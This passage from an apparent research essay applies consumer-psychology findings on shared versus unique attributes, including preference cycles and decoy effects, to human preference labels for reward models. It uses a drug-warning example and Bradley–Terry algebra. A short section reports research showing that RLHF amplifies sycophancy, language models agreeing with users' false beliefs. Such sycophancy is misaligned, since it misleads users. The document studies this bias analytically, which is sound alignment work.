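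Later work found exceptions. *Fashionably late* (Besharat, Langan and Nguyen, 2016) showed in its first experiment that a late brand could also overtake the pioneer with a new, nonalignable attribute. The paper examined how much value buyers saw in each attribute, and it makes sense that a new attribute would win if buyers valued it enough. *Can Followers Overcome Pioneers?* (2010) studied established brands moving into new products. In its three laboratory experiments, the success of a follower with better alignable attributes depended on how well the new product fitted its parent brand and on the order in which products appeared.

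A similar-sounding marketing result concerns a different contrast. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, distinguished "comparable" attributes such as price, which allow quick and exact comparisons, from "enriched" ones such as brand name, which are harder to compare but often mean more on their own. Comparable attributes counted for more when people chose between products, and enriched ones when people rated each product separately, so some preferences reversed between the two tasks.

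Price and brand are shared attributes, because every product in a shop has them. Nowlis and Simonson's finding is therefore about how easily people can compare two known values, whereas Slovic and MacPhillamy left one of the values out. The findings are still consistent, and Kivetz and Simonson suggest that the distinction between shared and unique attributes is a continuum. A seller can make a shared attribute behave like a unique one by describing it in different units or labels that buyers don't bother to convert. Two model responses could easily do this by accident, for example if one gives a limit in tablets per day and the other in milligrams.

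### Producing preference cycles

Kivetz and Simonson designed a test that needs no regression. They described three options on three attributes and left a different attribute blank for each option. This is their version with portable computers, with the range of values they told people to expect.

| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (85–200 MHz) | Unavailable | 166 MHz | 100 MHz |
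| Memory (4–32 MB) | 12 MB | Unavailable | 24 MB |
| Battery life (1–11 hours) | 8 hours | 3 hours | Unavailable |

Any two of these computers share exactly one attribute. A and B share battery life, where A is better. B and C share speed, where B is better, and C and A share memory, where C is better. Someone who compares each pair on its shared attribute will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each computer a single score cannot reproduce this preference cycle.

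In the most direct test, each person made all three choices for one product. People worked on unrelated problems between choices and were told not to look back. The predicted cycle appeared in 26 of 94 people choosing computers (28%), 20 of 142 choosing yogurts (14%) and 16 of 131 choosing cordless phones (12%).

Random choice explains very little of those last two percentages, even though someone who flipped a coin three times would produce the predicted cycle 12.5% of the time. Coin flips would produce the opposite cycle just as often, and only two of the 367 people produced it.

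Kivetz and Simonson also ran a version in which each person made only one choice per product, so nobody could try to be consistent. Groups of 41 to 61 people chose between each pair.

| Options | A over B | B over C | C over A | Three shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable computers | 62% | 64% | 79% | 31% |
| Health clubs | 66% | 65% | 70% | 30% |
| Yogurts | 61% | 69% | 70% | 29% |
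| Cordless phones | 66% | 64% | 64% | 27% |
| Candidates for Congress | 63% | 71% | 66% | 30% |

The option that was better on the shared attribute won a majority every time. Kivetz and Simonson multiply the three shares to estimate how many people would have shown the full cycle, which makes the strong assumption that a person's three choices would be independent. That assumption isn't really needed to interpret the group results. Anyone with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if everyone were consistent, the three shares in a row could add up to at most 200%. The actual sums range from 194% to 205%.

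These majorities could in principle come from people who are almost all consistent, but only if nearly everyone held one of three rankings (A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B) for all five kinds of option. It seems much more likely that the shared attribute influenced people's choices. The 12% to 28% from the direct test is better evidence of how many individuals have cycles. Kivetz and Simonson think these figures are too low, because people followed the shared attribute least often in the last of their three choices, when they could have remembered the first two.

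Preference cycles can have causes other than alignability. Medin and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment by Tversky in which every gamble had the same two attributes, a chance of winning and a prize, and the gambles differed slightly in both. People preferred each gamble to the next in the series but preferred the last to the first, apparently because they ignored small differences in probability until these added up to a large one. Kivetz and Simonson's result is informative about alignability because the direction of the cycle follows from which attribute each pair shares.

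### Guesses about missing values

A buyer might have a sensible reason to discount a unique attribute. Suppose computer A runs for 8 hours and nobody knows about computer C. If the buyer assumes that computers in the same shop tend to be alike, A's good battery suggests that C's is good too, and the expected difference shrinks. Let *x* be the known value and *m* the market average, and suppose that the buyer's guess for the missing value lies a fraction ρ of the way from *m* to *x*. The expected difference is then

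$$x-\big[m+\rho(x-m)\big]=(1-\rho)(x-m)$$

If the average is 6 hours and ρ is one half, A's expected lead is 1 hour instead of 2, so a buyer who gives the unique attribute half the weight is not making a mistake.

Kivetz and Simonson tested this by showing people all three options and only afterwards saying that one was out of stock. Everyone had the same information about the same products, so they had no reason to guess a missing battery life differently depending on which computer had sold out. People still usually chose the option that was better on the attribute the remaining two shared, in 65% to 68% of the choices between computers and 63% to 66% of those between yogurts. They made surprisingly little use of the third option, which they had just been asked to consider. They seem to have treated an attribute as shared or unique based on the two options still available.

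Kivetz and Simonson then tested whether buyers had been assuming average values for the missing information. They filled the gaps in the computer table with values close to the middle of each range. The majorities reversed, which rules out that explanation. 62% chose A over C, 64% chose B over A and 70% chose C over B. In each pair the winner was better on two of the three attributes, so people may just have counted attributes. The group's preferences again formed a cycle, even though the descriptions were now complete.

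The layout of the table didn't cause the cycles either. They were about as strong when Kivetz and Simonson listed only the known features of each option, without marking the missing ones, or described each option in a sentence. Tentative results suggest that the cycles also persist, though perhaps in weaker form, when people rate the two options individually on the same page. That would matter for datasets such as HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators scored each response with the other one in front of them.

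### Thinking harder, and carrying weights over

Two things did seem to reduce the effect. In one experiment, 150 people rated the importance of the three attributes before they chose. Computer B's share against C fell from 64% to 43%, and yogurt C's share against A fell from 70% to 50%. In another, 190 people filled in a questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. High scorers more often chose the option that was worse on the shared attribute in the same two pairs and in one pair of phones.

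Kivetz and Simonson conclude that people who like to think are less influenced by missing information. Their table suggests a slightly narrower conclusion, because in five of the six other pairs the high scorers followed the shared attribute more often than the low scorers did. With phones, for example, the high scorers chose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 93% of the time and A over C 71% of the time, which suggests that the group had a firm ranking of A, B and C. Perhaps people who like to think have more settled tastes, which only sometimes agree with the shared attribute. Kivetz and Simonson mention this possibility too. The groups had only 21 to 49 people, so I wouldn't rely on any single percentage.

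People also found choices easier when they picked the option that was better on the shared attribute. In a study of 170 people choosing yogurts and phones, they rated the difficulty of these choices 3.4 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.1 when they picked the other option, although the difference was clear only for yogurts. They picked the option that was better on the shared attribute in 68% of the choices they found easy and 57% of those they found difficult. An annotator's confidence may therefore be a poor sign that the annotator took everything into account.

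The extra weight people give a shared attribute can carry over to later choices. Kivetz and Simonson had 348 people make two choices with missing information and then a third with none missing. Among those choosing yogurts, some had seen taste as the shared attribute in both earlier pairs, and others had seen vitamins. Both groups then chose between the same two yogurts, one better on taste and the other on vitamins, and the yogurts' shares differed by 26 percentage points between the groups. For computers the difference was 15 points. When about ten minutes of unrelated tasks separated the earlier choices from the last one, the differences were 23 points for yogurts and 12 for computers, though the difference for computers could have been due to chance. Annotators often judge long runs of similar pairs, so a batch in which clarity is repeatedly the matched difference could conceivably raise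 the weight of clarity in later pairs as well.

After choosing, people also rated an attribute as more important if it had been shared in their pair, by an average of 0.8 points out of 10 for computers and 1.2 for yogurts and phones. Annotators' answers when asked afterwards what mattered to them would probably reflect some of this shift, so they would not be an independent check on the annotators' choices.

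### Mention, memory and choice

These experiments measure different things. What people mention, what they remember and what affects their choice can differ, and Kivetz and Simonson's data contain an example of each.

They asked 115 museum visitors to explain each choice in writing before marking it. The visitors cited an attribute as a reason for their choice 59% of the time when it was shared and 40% when it was unique. Among 64 people who thought aloud, the figures were 51% and 40%. People clearly did not ignore the unique attributes, and the gap in mentions is fairly modest.

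When an option was worse on the shared attribute, participants cited its missing value as a drawback in 20% of their written explanations, for example by complaining that a long drive to the health club would make workouts too time-consuming. When the same option was better on the shared attribute, they did so in only 10%. In another 12%, they explicitly said that the missing value didn't matter ("Usually driving time is not a problem for me"), compared with 1% when the option was worse. People seem to have leaned toward an option based on the shared attribute and then interpreted the missing values to fit. Kivetz and Simonson acknowledge that they can't tell whether people do this before deciding or to justify a decision they have already made.

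That makes stated reasons a doubtful guide to how much weight annotators give an attribute. Someone could count how often the written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference mention unmatched content, and a low count would suggest that annotators give it little weight. But an annotator who had already chosen answer A for its layout might well write that most people know about blood thinners anyway. That would count as a mention of the warning, even though the annotator gave it no weight.

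The effect on memory is even less reliable. Zhang and Markman found better recall for alignable attributes, in line with the earlier picture experiments. Kivetz and Simonson found that people remembered an attribute's exact value better when the other option's value was missing. Their explanation is that someone comparing two battery lives only needs to know which is longer, while someone who sees only one value has to think about the value itself. So people remembered unique values well and still gave them less weight. They also correctly recalled which values were missing 97% of the time, so the lower weight can't be due to a failure to notice the gaps.

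Choices matter most for reward models because they go into the training set. The evidence that matched differences get more weight in judgments and choices comes mainly from the findings on students' grades, late brands and cycles. The video game and college experiments measured what people mention, so they support this claim only to the extent that what people mention reflects the weight they give it.

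### From product tables to paragraphs

Of the materials in these experiments, the college descriptions most resemble a model response. They were continuous prose, about six sentences long, with some filler shared by both colleges. The sentence versions of the computer descriptions gave only two facts per computer. Kivetz and Simonson also tested four options with four attributes and found that the cycles were, if anything, stronger. They expect people to rely even more on shared attributes as choices become more complex. That would be a problem for comparing long answers, but going from three attributes to four is only a small increase in complexity.

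Participants in most of the experiments also knew what to look for. The introduction to each computer problem named speed, memory and battery life and gave the range of each, even when the descriptions didn't mark the gaps. A reader of two ibuprofen answers gets no such list unless the guidelines provide one. People in the computer task underweighted unique attributes even though they knew what was missing. With long text, annotators could underweight the warning in the same way and could also fail to notice it, so the total effect might be larger.

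Much of the difficulty in using unique attributes came from uncertainty about the other option. Annotators, however, mostly avoid this uncertainty because they can check what answer A leaves out. They must still decide how much weight to give a warning without another warning to compare it with, which Lindemann and Markman suspected experts would find easier.

In the student and computer pairs, each option also had one attribute that the other lacked, a balance that pairs of texts often don't have. A judge could weigh student A's aptitude score against student B's need to achieve as well as against the English scores. An undecided judge could treat the two unique scores as cancelling out and decide by the English scores. In the ibuprofen pair, the warning is the only unmatched content, so answer A has nothing unique to offset it.

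## When the effect weakens or reverses, and whether it is an error

People sometimes give nonalignable differences as much weight as alignable ones, or more. Researchers usually detect this by describing two brands, one better on the shared attributes and one better on the unique attributes, and comparing people's preferences under different conditions. If preferences move toward the brand with the better unique attributes, those attributes have gained weight. The studies can't show whether the new weight is closer to the right one, because they have no independent measure of which brand is better.

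### Motivation, timing and knowledge

In 2001 Zhang and Markman followed up their work on late brands with a study of involvement, or how much a choice matters to the person making it. Xie, Mattila and Kerstetter, in *Use of Alignable and Nonalignable Attributes in Decision Making*, summarise the study as finding that unique attributes take more effort to evaluate and that more involved consumers were more motivated to make that effort.

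An earlier paper by Mantel and Kardes (1999) suggests that effort can also increase bias. They distinguished comparing brands attribute by attribute from relying on an overall attitude to each brand. Comparing attributes takes more effort, yet it was associated with a stronger bias toward the unique features of whichever brand people started from. Both findings can hold if the effect of effort depends on how people use it. An annotator who carefully matches the two ibuprofen answers line by line could still neglect the warning, while one who works out what each answer is worth to a reader has a better chance of giving credit for it.

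*Consuming Now or Later* (Malkoc, Zauberman and Ulu, 2005) reports two experiments, one with real outcomes, in which people attended relatively more to nonalignable differences when the outcome of their choice lay in the distant future. The shift appeared in preferences, choices and written explanations, and differences in involvement didn't account for it. The usual explanation is that people think more abstractly about distant events.

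In four studies, Sun, Hean and Lee (2019), in *Shaping Consumer Preference Using Alignable Attributes*, also found a link with abstract thinking. Prevention-oriented people, who focus on avoiding mistakes and losses, thought more concretely and relied more on alignable attributes. Promotion-oriented people, who focus on gains, thought more abstractly, and nonalignable attributes influenced them more.

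Upgrades are a special case because the buyer already owns one of the options. University of Washington's *Bargain or waste of money* (2006) describes research by Erica Okada on markets where improved models appear often. Owners of an older model found it hard to upgrade because they felt they would be wasting the money they had spent on it. A new function may justify an upgrade more easily than an improvement to an existing one, since it duplicates less of what the owner has paid for. That would favour unique attributes for a reason unrelated to ease of comparison, and that reason wouldn't apply to annotators, who own neither response.

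The clearest reversals have come from people who know the product well. *The Difference Between Differences* (Nam, Wang and Lee, 2012) reports four studies in which experts sought out nonalignable attributes more actively than novices did and relied on them more than on alignable ones when choosing a brand. Novices also used a nonalignable attribute more after the researchers motivated them more or taught them about the product.

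Zhang, Wen and Hou (2021), in *The Effect of Attribute Alignability on Product Purchase*, studied familiarity, which they distinguish from expertise (many people are familiar with cars, but few are experts). Their first experiment compared mobile phones with an invented "portable monitoring player". These products differ in many ways besides familiarity, so a later experiment used only digital cameras and explained every feature to some students but not to others. The researchers also measured whether students saw themselves as separate from other people ("independent") or connected to them ("interdependent"). The table gives average purchase intentions.

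| Product | Students | Brand better on shared attributes | Brand better on unique attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (familiar) | All | 4.10 | 4.58 |
| Monitoring player (unfamiliar) | All | 4.72 | 3.91 |
| Camera, features explained | Interdependent | 4.27 | 5.47 |
| Camera, no explanation | Interdependent | 5.22 | 4.37 |
| Camera, features explained | Independent | 4.16 | 4.70 |
| Camera, no explanation | Independent | 4.32 | 4.89 |

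Explaining the features reversed interdependent students' preference, whereas independent students preferred the brand with better unique attributes with or without the explanation. This is encouraging for annotation, because developers can give annotators explanations too. But the researchers had told participants what alignable and nonalignable attributes were before collecting any preferences, which may have prompted some to think more about unique attributes.

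The students' ratings of how attractive the attributes were also give little reason to think that the explanation brought choices closer to what people valued. Among students who had heard the explanation, one camera led by 1.93 points on the shared attributes and the other by 1.34 on the unique ones. Among those who hadn't, the leads were 1.03 on the shared attributes and 1.86 on the unique ones. In both groups, the interdependent students preferred the camera with the smaller lead. Familiar buyers may have overweighted novelty. The comparison is rough, because the ratings pool both kinds of student.

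### Similar options and uncertain ones

How similar the options seem can also change how much weight people give to shared and unique attributes. Xie and colleagues asked 86 students to choose between two popcorns for a party, using descriptions adapted from Zhang and Markman's 2001 study. When the popcorns came from different companies, 51% preferred the one with better shared attributes and 29% preferred the one with better unique attributes. When both came from the same company, 24% preferred the one with better shared attributes and 51% the one with better unique attributes.

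They argue that unfamiliar companies make the choice feel uncertain, so people turn to attributes they can compare directly. When both products come from one company, people mainly need to tell them apart, and unique attributes help them do that. In a second study, 58 students chose between two hotels that had either 2 or 12 features in common. The hotel with better unique attributes was chosen by 33% of students when the hotels shared 12 features and 20% when they shared 2. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance, and most students chose the other hotel in both conditions.

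*The Effect of Attribute Alignability on Service Evaluation* (Sun, Hean and Lee, 2012) found that uncertainty had the opposite effect. People relied more on alignable attributes for experience services, whose quality customers can judge after using them. They shifted toward nonalignable attributes for credence services, such as much medical care, whose quality customers can't easily judge even after use. Two more studies varied the ambiguity of customer reviews and people's confidence in their own judgment, with similar results.

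The two kinds of uncertainty may differ. Someone who doubts an unknown popcorn company can still trust a direct comparison of calories. But a person choosing a surgeon may find waiting times and prices easy to compare but of little use for judging skill, and so look for other evidence of skill.

### Making unlike options comparable

People can also find shared attributes by thinking about the options more abstractly. Johnson (1984), in *Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives*, asked how people choose between products such as a stereo and a bicycle. A stereo's power doesn't correspond to a bicycle's number of gears. A buyer could judge the overall value of each product and compare those values, or could compare the products on a more abstract attribute that both have, such as how much use they would get.

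Johnson had 11 students think aloud about how someone else would make such choices, then had 12 students make choices themselves. Judges rated how abstract each attribute was from 0 to 10. The average for attributes on which students compared the products was:

| Pair | Choices by others | Own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same product, such as two televisions | 4.33 | 2.25 |
| Related products, such as a television and a stereo | 5.95 | 5.88 |
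| Unrelated products, such as a television and a car | 7.11 | 7.25 |

For unrelated products, the most common comparison was on "necessity". Students also made fewer comparisons per pair as the products became less alike. Eye movements showed that most students spent relatively more time moving among the attributes of one product, which suggests that they were also forming overall evaluations. But Johnson points out that this pattern is hard to interpret, because students would also need to look at several of a refrigerator's attributes to judge how necessary it is. Students' self-rated product knowledge made no difference to how abstract their comparisons were.

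An annotator could treat the bleeding warning in the same way. Only ibuprofen answer B warns about blood thinners, but both answers are safe to some degree, so the warning can count toward a matched difference in safety, with B the safer answer. This comparison is less precise, because "somewhat safer" could cover anything from a stock reminder to a warning that prevents a serious bleed. Johnson contrasts a car that gets 25.5 miles per gallon with one that is "economical", and speculates that people may prefer concrete comparisons partly because they lead to fewer mistakes.

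### Attributes measured in different units

Even when both options have a value for every attribute, the format of those values can affect how people compare the options. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two experiments on this, with 954 participants after exclusions. Attribute values are commensurable if they are on a common scale, such as two ratings out of 10, and incommensurable if they aren't, such as processor speed in gigahertz and memory in gigabytes.

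Participants chose among three products, mostly laptops. The main contenders were X, which had the better processor, and Y, which had more memory. The third product was a decoy designed to make one of them more popular. One kind of decoy was slightly worse than X on both attributes, which tends to make people choose X more often (the attraction effect). Another kind had an even faster processor than X but even less memory, which made X the middle option. This also tends to make X more popular (the compromise effect).

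Hayes and colleagues measured how often people chose the favoured product over its rival, with 50% meaning that the decoy had no effect.

| Values shown | Attraction | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: features in different units | 68.2% | 65.4% |
| Experiment 1: features rated out of 10 | 52.7% | 47.7% |
| Experiment 1: two reviewers' ratings out of 10 | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| Experiment 2: features in different units | 59.8% | 58.1% |
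| Experiment 2: features as percentages | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Experiment 2: reviewers' ratings on different scales | 60.8% | 55.8% |
| Experiment 2: reviewers' ratings as percentages | 50.5% | 46.6% |

The decoys worked only when the scales differed. In the second experiment, the effect persisted when one reviewer's scale ran from 1.8 to 5.2 and the other's from 2 to 36, so using ratings doesn't in itself remove it.

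Hayes and colleagues propose that a person's attention moves among comparisons until one option has enough support. They suggest that people mostly compare speed with speed and memory with memory when the units differ, which favours the product that resembles the decoy. When both attributes are rated on a common scale, people would also compare one product's speed rating with another's memory rating, and these extra comparisons would cancel the advantage. A statistical model built on this idea fitted both choices and response times well. The researchers acknowledge, however, that people might instead have added up the ratings when the scale allowed it.

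These results are related to alignability but don't test it. Every laptop had a known value on both attributes, so all the attributes were shared. Attributes are commensurable if they can be compared with each other, and shared if both options have a value on them. Attributes can be commensurable without all being shared. Slovic and MacPhillamy put all their students' scores on one scale, and the shared score still got extra weight. In both cases, people rely on the comparisons a format makes easy. A clearer layout and a bleeding warning have no common unit, so people probably find it easier to compare layout with layout than layout with warning.

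### Whether giving less weight is a mistake

A person who gives a unique attribute less weight may be making a sensible inference about what is missing. Lindemann and Markman cite Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992), who found that bicycle experts took missing information into account more often than less knowledgeable people did. An expert who sees no mention of a bicycle's brakes can guess what they are probably like and judge the bicycle accordingly. But one person choosing between colleges in Lindemann and Markman's study inferred that one college was smaller from a matched fact, the accessible teachers. That person inferred nothing from the missing facts about teaching and reputation.

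Inferring a missing value can increase the weight of a unique attribute as well as reduce it. A buyer who suspects that sellers leave out bad news should assume that an unlisted battery life is poor, which makes the other computer's listed battery life more of an advantage.

Annotators have no hidden value to guess, but they may still infer how important the warning is. If answer A seems competent and doesn't mention blood thinners, an annotator with no medical training might conclude that the risk is minor. That inference is reasonable, but it fails when the model that wrote answer A has left out something important.

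Another defence is that uncertain impressions deserve less weight. Suppose an annotator has an impression *s* of how much a difference is worth, and μ is the typical worth of differences of that kind. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

$$\hat d=\mu+w(s-\mu),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where τ² is how much the true values vary and σ² is how much error the impression contains. The noisier the impression, the smaller *w* becomes and the closer the estimate moves to the typical value.

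The annotator's impression might be that answer A's clearer layout is worth 2 points and answer B's warning is worth 3. The layouts are easy to judge side by side, so *w* is 0.8 for the layout, but the warning has no counterpart in answer A, so its *w* is 0.5. If μ is zero for both, the estimates are 1.6 for the layout and 1.5 for the warning, and the annotator reasonably chooses A.

The weak point is the assumption that μ is zero. That makes sense for layout, where either answer might have been clearer, but warnings about serious drug interactions are usually worth something. If a typical warning is worth 3 points, the estimate for this one stays at 3 however uncertain the annotator is, and B wins. Uncertainty is a reason to rate excellent and mediocre warnings more alike, roughly as Lindemann and Markman's raters did with statements they saw alone, but it is a poor reason to treat all warnings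 as nearly worthless.

The strongest evidence against both defences is that people weigh a known value differently depending on the option it is compared with. Computer A's battery life seems to have counted for more when the rival's battery life was also listed than when it was missing. Kivetz and Simonson's out-of-stock test suggests that guesses about the missing value are unlikely to explain this difference.

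Sun and colleagues found in 2012 that people moved toward unique attributes as uncertainty rose, which also fits badly with a simple discount for uncertainty. This finding isn't decisive, because uncertainty about a surgeon may also make the shared attributes less informative.

Even careful annotators can show these effects. Someone with two minutes per pair may do well to go by what is easy to compare, and the resulting choice can be reasonable given the time but still differ from what they would prefer on reflection. That difference matters for training a reward model even when the choice was reasonable, because the model learns only from the label.

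### What a study would have to control

A study that calls the effect a distortion has to show that annotators undervalue the same content because of what it is compared with. Finding that they chose a clearer layout over a warning isn't enough, since they might value clarity more.

Rotating the same content between matched and unmatched roles, as Lindemann and Markman did, helps with this. Researchers would also need to know whether annotators read and understood the warning, because overlooking it and underweighting it require different remedies.

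Researchers would also have to check what annotators infer about the shared attributes. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One* (Chernev, 2007) found that people judged a product specialising in one attribute to be better on that attribute than an all-in-one product, even when the two were identical on it. Similarly, if two answers give the same dosing instructions but only one adds a warning, an annotator might give the warning full credit but assume that the answer containing it explains the dose less well. An annotator who then chose the other answer would seem to have neglected the warning, and only a separate question about the dosing instructions would show otherwise.

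One test does not require measuring how important the warning is. Suppose we add a weak but accurate warning to answer A, such as "check with a pharmacist if you take other medicines", and call the result A+. If annotators with plenty of time agree that A+ is at least as good as A, then B should beat A+ no more often than it beats A. But annotators can now compare B's warning with the one in A+, and B's is much better. If B wins 45% of the time against A and 60% against A+, the added warning has made A lose more often, even though annotators agreed it did not make the answer worse.

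That result would be hard to defend as a matter of taste. The instructions in every condition should tell annotators beforehand that warnings matter, because otherwise someone could argue that the second warning taught them this. The instructions should also say that both answers are complete, so that annotators don't imagine content beyond the text.

### Conditions in paid annotation

None of these experiments involved paid annotators, so matching their conditions to annotation work is inference. Several features of the work seem likely to increase reliance on alignable differences. Annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's question and don't live with the consequences, which suggests low involvement, although having to justify each choice in writing may raise it. They submit a choice and move on to the next pair, so the outcome is close in time. Where supervisors check their work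 and can remove people who make too many errors, annotators have reason to focus on avoiding mistakes, as prevention-oriented consumers do.

Other features of the task probably give nonalignable differences more weight. The two responses answer the same prompt and often come from the same model, so they are more like two popcorns from one company than like rival brands. When they are nearly identical, an extra warning may be the easiest way to tell them apart. Claims that annotators can't verify could have a similar effect if they resemble credence services, though annotators have fact-checking tools that a surgeon's patients mostly lack.

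Among the factors that weaken or reverse the effect, raters' knowledge of the subject is likely to vary most. A pharmacist rating answers about ibuprofen resembles the experts in Nam and colleagues' studies, while a generalist may be closer to the students who got no explanation of the cameras. The same generalist might know a lot about cooking and judge recipes differently. A dataset that pools such judgments could underweight unmatched content on some topics and overweight it on others, so an average across topics might show almost no effect.

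## Mathematical analysis of what a reward model learns

If annotators give unmatched content less weight, we can work out much of what a reward model would learn from them with simple algebra. The annotator model used here is only illustrative. Its weights are round numbers rather than estimates, and nobody has fitted it to judgments of language-model responses.

### Two weights for two kinds of difference

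Let *D*<sub>al</sub> be response A's lead over response B on the alignable differences, measured in considered value, and *D*<sub>non</sub> its lead on the nonalignable ones. The full considered difference is their sum. Assume that the log-odds of an annotator choosing A are

$$\ell_{AB}=a\,D_{\mathrm{al}}+n\,D_{\mathrm{non}},\qquad a>n>0$$

If *a* and *n* were both 1, choices would follow considered value apart from random error. Suppose instead that *a* = 1 and *n* = 0.5, and that two answers about ibuprofen differ in two ways: A leads by 1 on clarity, and B has a warning worth 1.5. The considered difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so annotators who gave both differences full weight would choose A 38% of the time. Because the warning gets only half weight, the observed log-odds are 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and annotators choose A 56% of the time. A reward model trained on this pair scores A 0.25 above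 B, when it should score A 0.5 below B.

To find when such a reversal happens, call A's alignable lead *u* and B's nonalignable lead *v*. B is better on reflection if *u* < *v*, and annotators usually choose A if *au* > *nv*. Both hold when

$$\frac{n}{a}<\frac{u}{v}<1$$

Here *u*/*v* is 2/3, which lies between 1/2 and 1. If the warning were worth 10, B would win easily despite the warning's reduced weight, but the reward model would learn a lead of 4 for B instead of 9. Reversals therefore occur when the unmatched content is worth only moderately more than the matched difference.

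More labels don't help, because each one reflects the same extra weight on clarity. A single annotator picks the worse answer 56% of the time, the majority vote of 101 annotators picks it about 90% of the time, and the majority vote of 1,001 almost always does.

The formula also covers the test in which a researcher adds a weak warning to answer A. If the added warning is worth *w*, both answers now have one, and the difference between them is alignable. The log-odds for A change from *au* − *nv* to *au* − *a*(*v* − *w*), which is lower whenever

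$$w<\Big(1-\frac{n}{a}\Big)v$$

With these numbers, adding a warning worth less than 0.75 to A reduces how often A is chosen. A warning worth 0.25 makes A better when judged on reflection, but it raises B's share of the choices from 44% to 56%.

### When one score per response fits perfectly

If every answer in a dataset gives the dose with some degree of clarity, and only some answers include a standard warning, then a score of *a* times the clarity, plus 0.75 for a warning, reproduces every choice rate. This works because clarity is always shared and the warning counts only when one answer lacks it. A reward model that learns this score fits the data perfectly but gives the warning half its considered value. A dataset can therefore be biased even if it contains no preference cycles.

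Pairs in which both answers have the warning don't correct this, because the warning cancels out. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result about a different problem, language models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They divide responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can separate the average rewards of the two groups. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, the group with the higher average log-odds of being preferred in mixed pairs also gets the higher average reward.

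For warnings, a mixed pair has a warning in only one answer, so the warning is a nonalignable difference. The reward model would therefore learn whether warnings are good from the comparisons in which annotators underweight them.

Underweighting alone doesn't make the reward for warnings negative. If answers with and without warnings are equally clear on average, warnings have an average advantage of 0.75 in the mixed pairs, which is too small but still positive. The sign can change if warnings tend to come with worse layout, as in the ibuprofen pair. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the average log-odds can differ in direction from the share of pairs won. Suppose warnings lose nine pairs by log-odds of 0.25 each and win a tenth, where almost everyone sees that the warning is vital, by 4. The average is about +0.18, so the reward model learns to favour warnings even though they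 lose most pairs.

Optimisation then changes how often the language model gives warnings. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting away. If the language model starts with warnings in 30% of its answers and β is 0.5, different reward gaps lead to these rates:

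| Reward for including a warning | Answers with a warning after training |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (considered value) | 90% |
| 0.75 (half weight, clarity balanced) | 66% |
| −0.25 (warnings come with worse layout) | 21% |

Shapira and colleagues found the corresponding pattern for agreement with false beliefs. Public reward models scored agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated many responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

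### Alignability belongs to the pair

A reward model that scores each response separately cannot account for whether its content is matched, because that depends on the response it is compared with. Suppose some answers have no warning, some have a weak one worth 1, and some have a strong one worth 3. Against an answer with no warning, a warning is unmatched and counts for half its worth, so the weak and strong warnings add 0.5 and 1.5 to the log-odds of being preferred. Against each other, the warnings are matched and count in full, so the strong one leads by 2. Scores that fit the first two comparisons must put the warnings 1 apart, so no set of scores fits all three.

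If the pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit assigns a score of 0 to a response with no warning, about 0.29 to one with a weak warning and about 1.88 to one with a strong warning. The strong warning gets nearly two thirds of its considered value, while the weak one gets less than a third. A language model trained on these scores would get little reward for adding a modest but useful caution.

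Alignability can also make responses of equal worth look better and worse. Suppose three responses cover three attributes as follows, with considered values in the cells:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | None | 4 |
| B | None | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | None | 1 | 4 |

A and B share attribute 2, on which A leads by 2. A's unique content is worth 1 and B's is worth 3, so B leads by 2 on the nonalignable differences. The two leads cancel on reflection, but annotators give nonalignable differences only half weight, so the observed log-odds for A are 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and annotators choose A 73% of the time. The same arithmetic gives B a log-odds lead of 1 over C, and C a lead of 1 over A. Kivetz and Simonson produced this kind of preference cycle with portable computers.

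Comparing options attribute by attribute can produce cycles. In the 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky studied when this happens, using a general additive difference model in which people evaluate the difference on each attribute and add up the results. The two-weight model has a similar form, except that the weight of an attribute depends on whether both options have it.

The scores that the reward model learns from the cycle depend on which pairs annotators see. If they see all three pairs equally often, the model gives all three responses the same score, which matches the annotators' considered values. If they never see A with C, the model is fitted only to A's lead of 1 over B and B's lead of 1 over C. It then scores A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, and predicts that annotators would choose A over C 88% of the time, when they would actually choose C 73% of the time. If the missing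 pair were A and B instead, B would get the highest score.

The error also occurs when the pair is rare but present. If annotators see A with C a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the scores are about 1.5, 0.7 and 0. Missing pairs are common in practice. When an annotator picks the best of four responses and developers turn that choice into three pairs, the three pairs among the rejected responses are missing from the data.

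*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that explains the equal scores. It assumes that developers know the true choice rate for every pair, allow each response any score, and draw the two responses in a comparison independently from the same pool. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their average win rate against the pool, a voting rule called the Borda count. This is because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one; otherwise, changing its score would improve the fit. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, a response with a higher win rate gets a higher score.

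In the evenly sampled cycle, each response wins 73% of the time against one rival and 27% against the other, so all three average 50%. But these averages depend on how often each response appears in the pool. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer. If the pool contains twice as many copies of B as of A or C, and comparisons between copies of the same response count as ties, the average win rates become 56% for A, 50% for B and 44% for C. A now ranks highest because B, which it usually beats, appears more often, even though people's preferences between each pair haven't changed.

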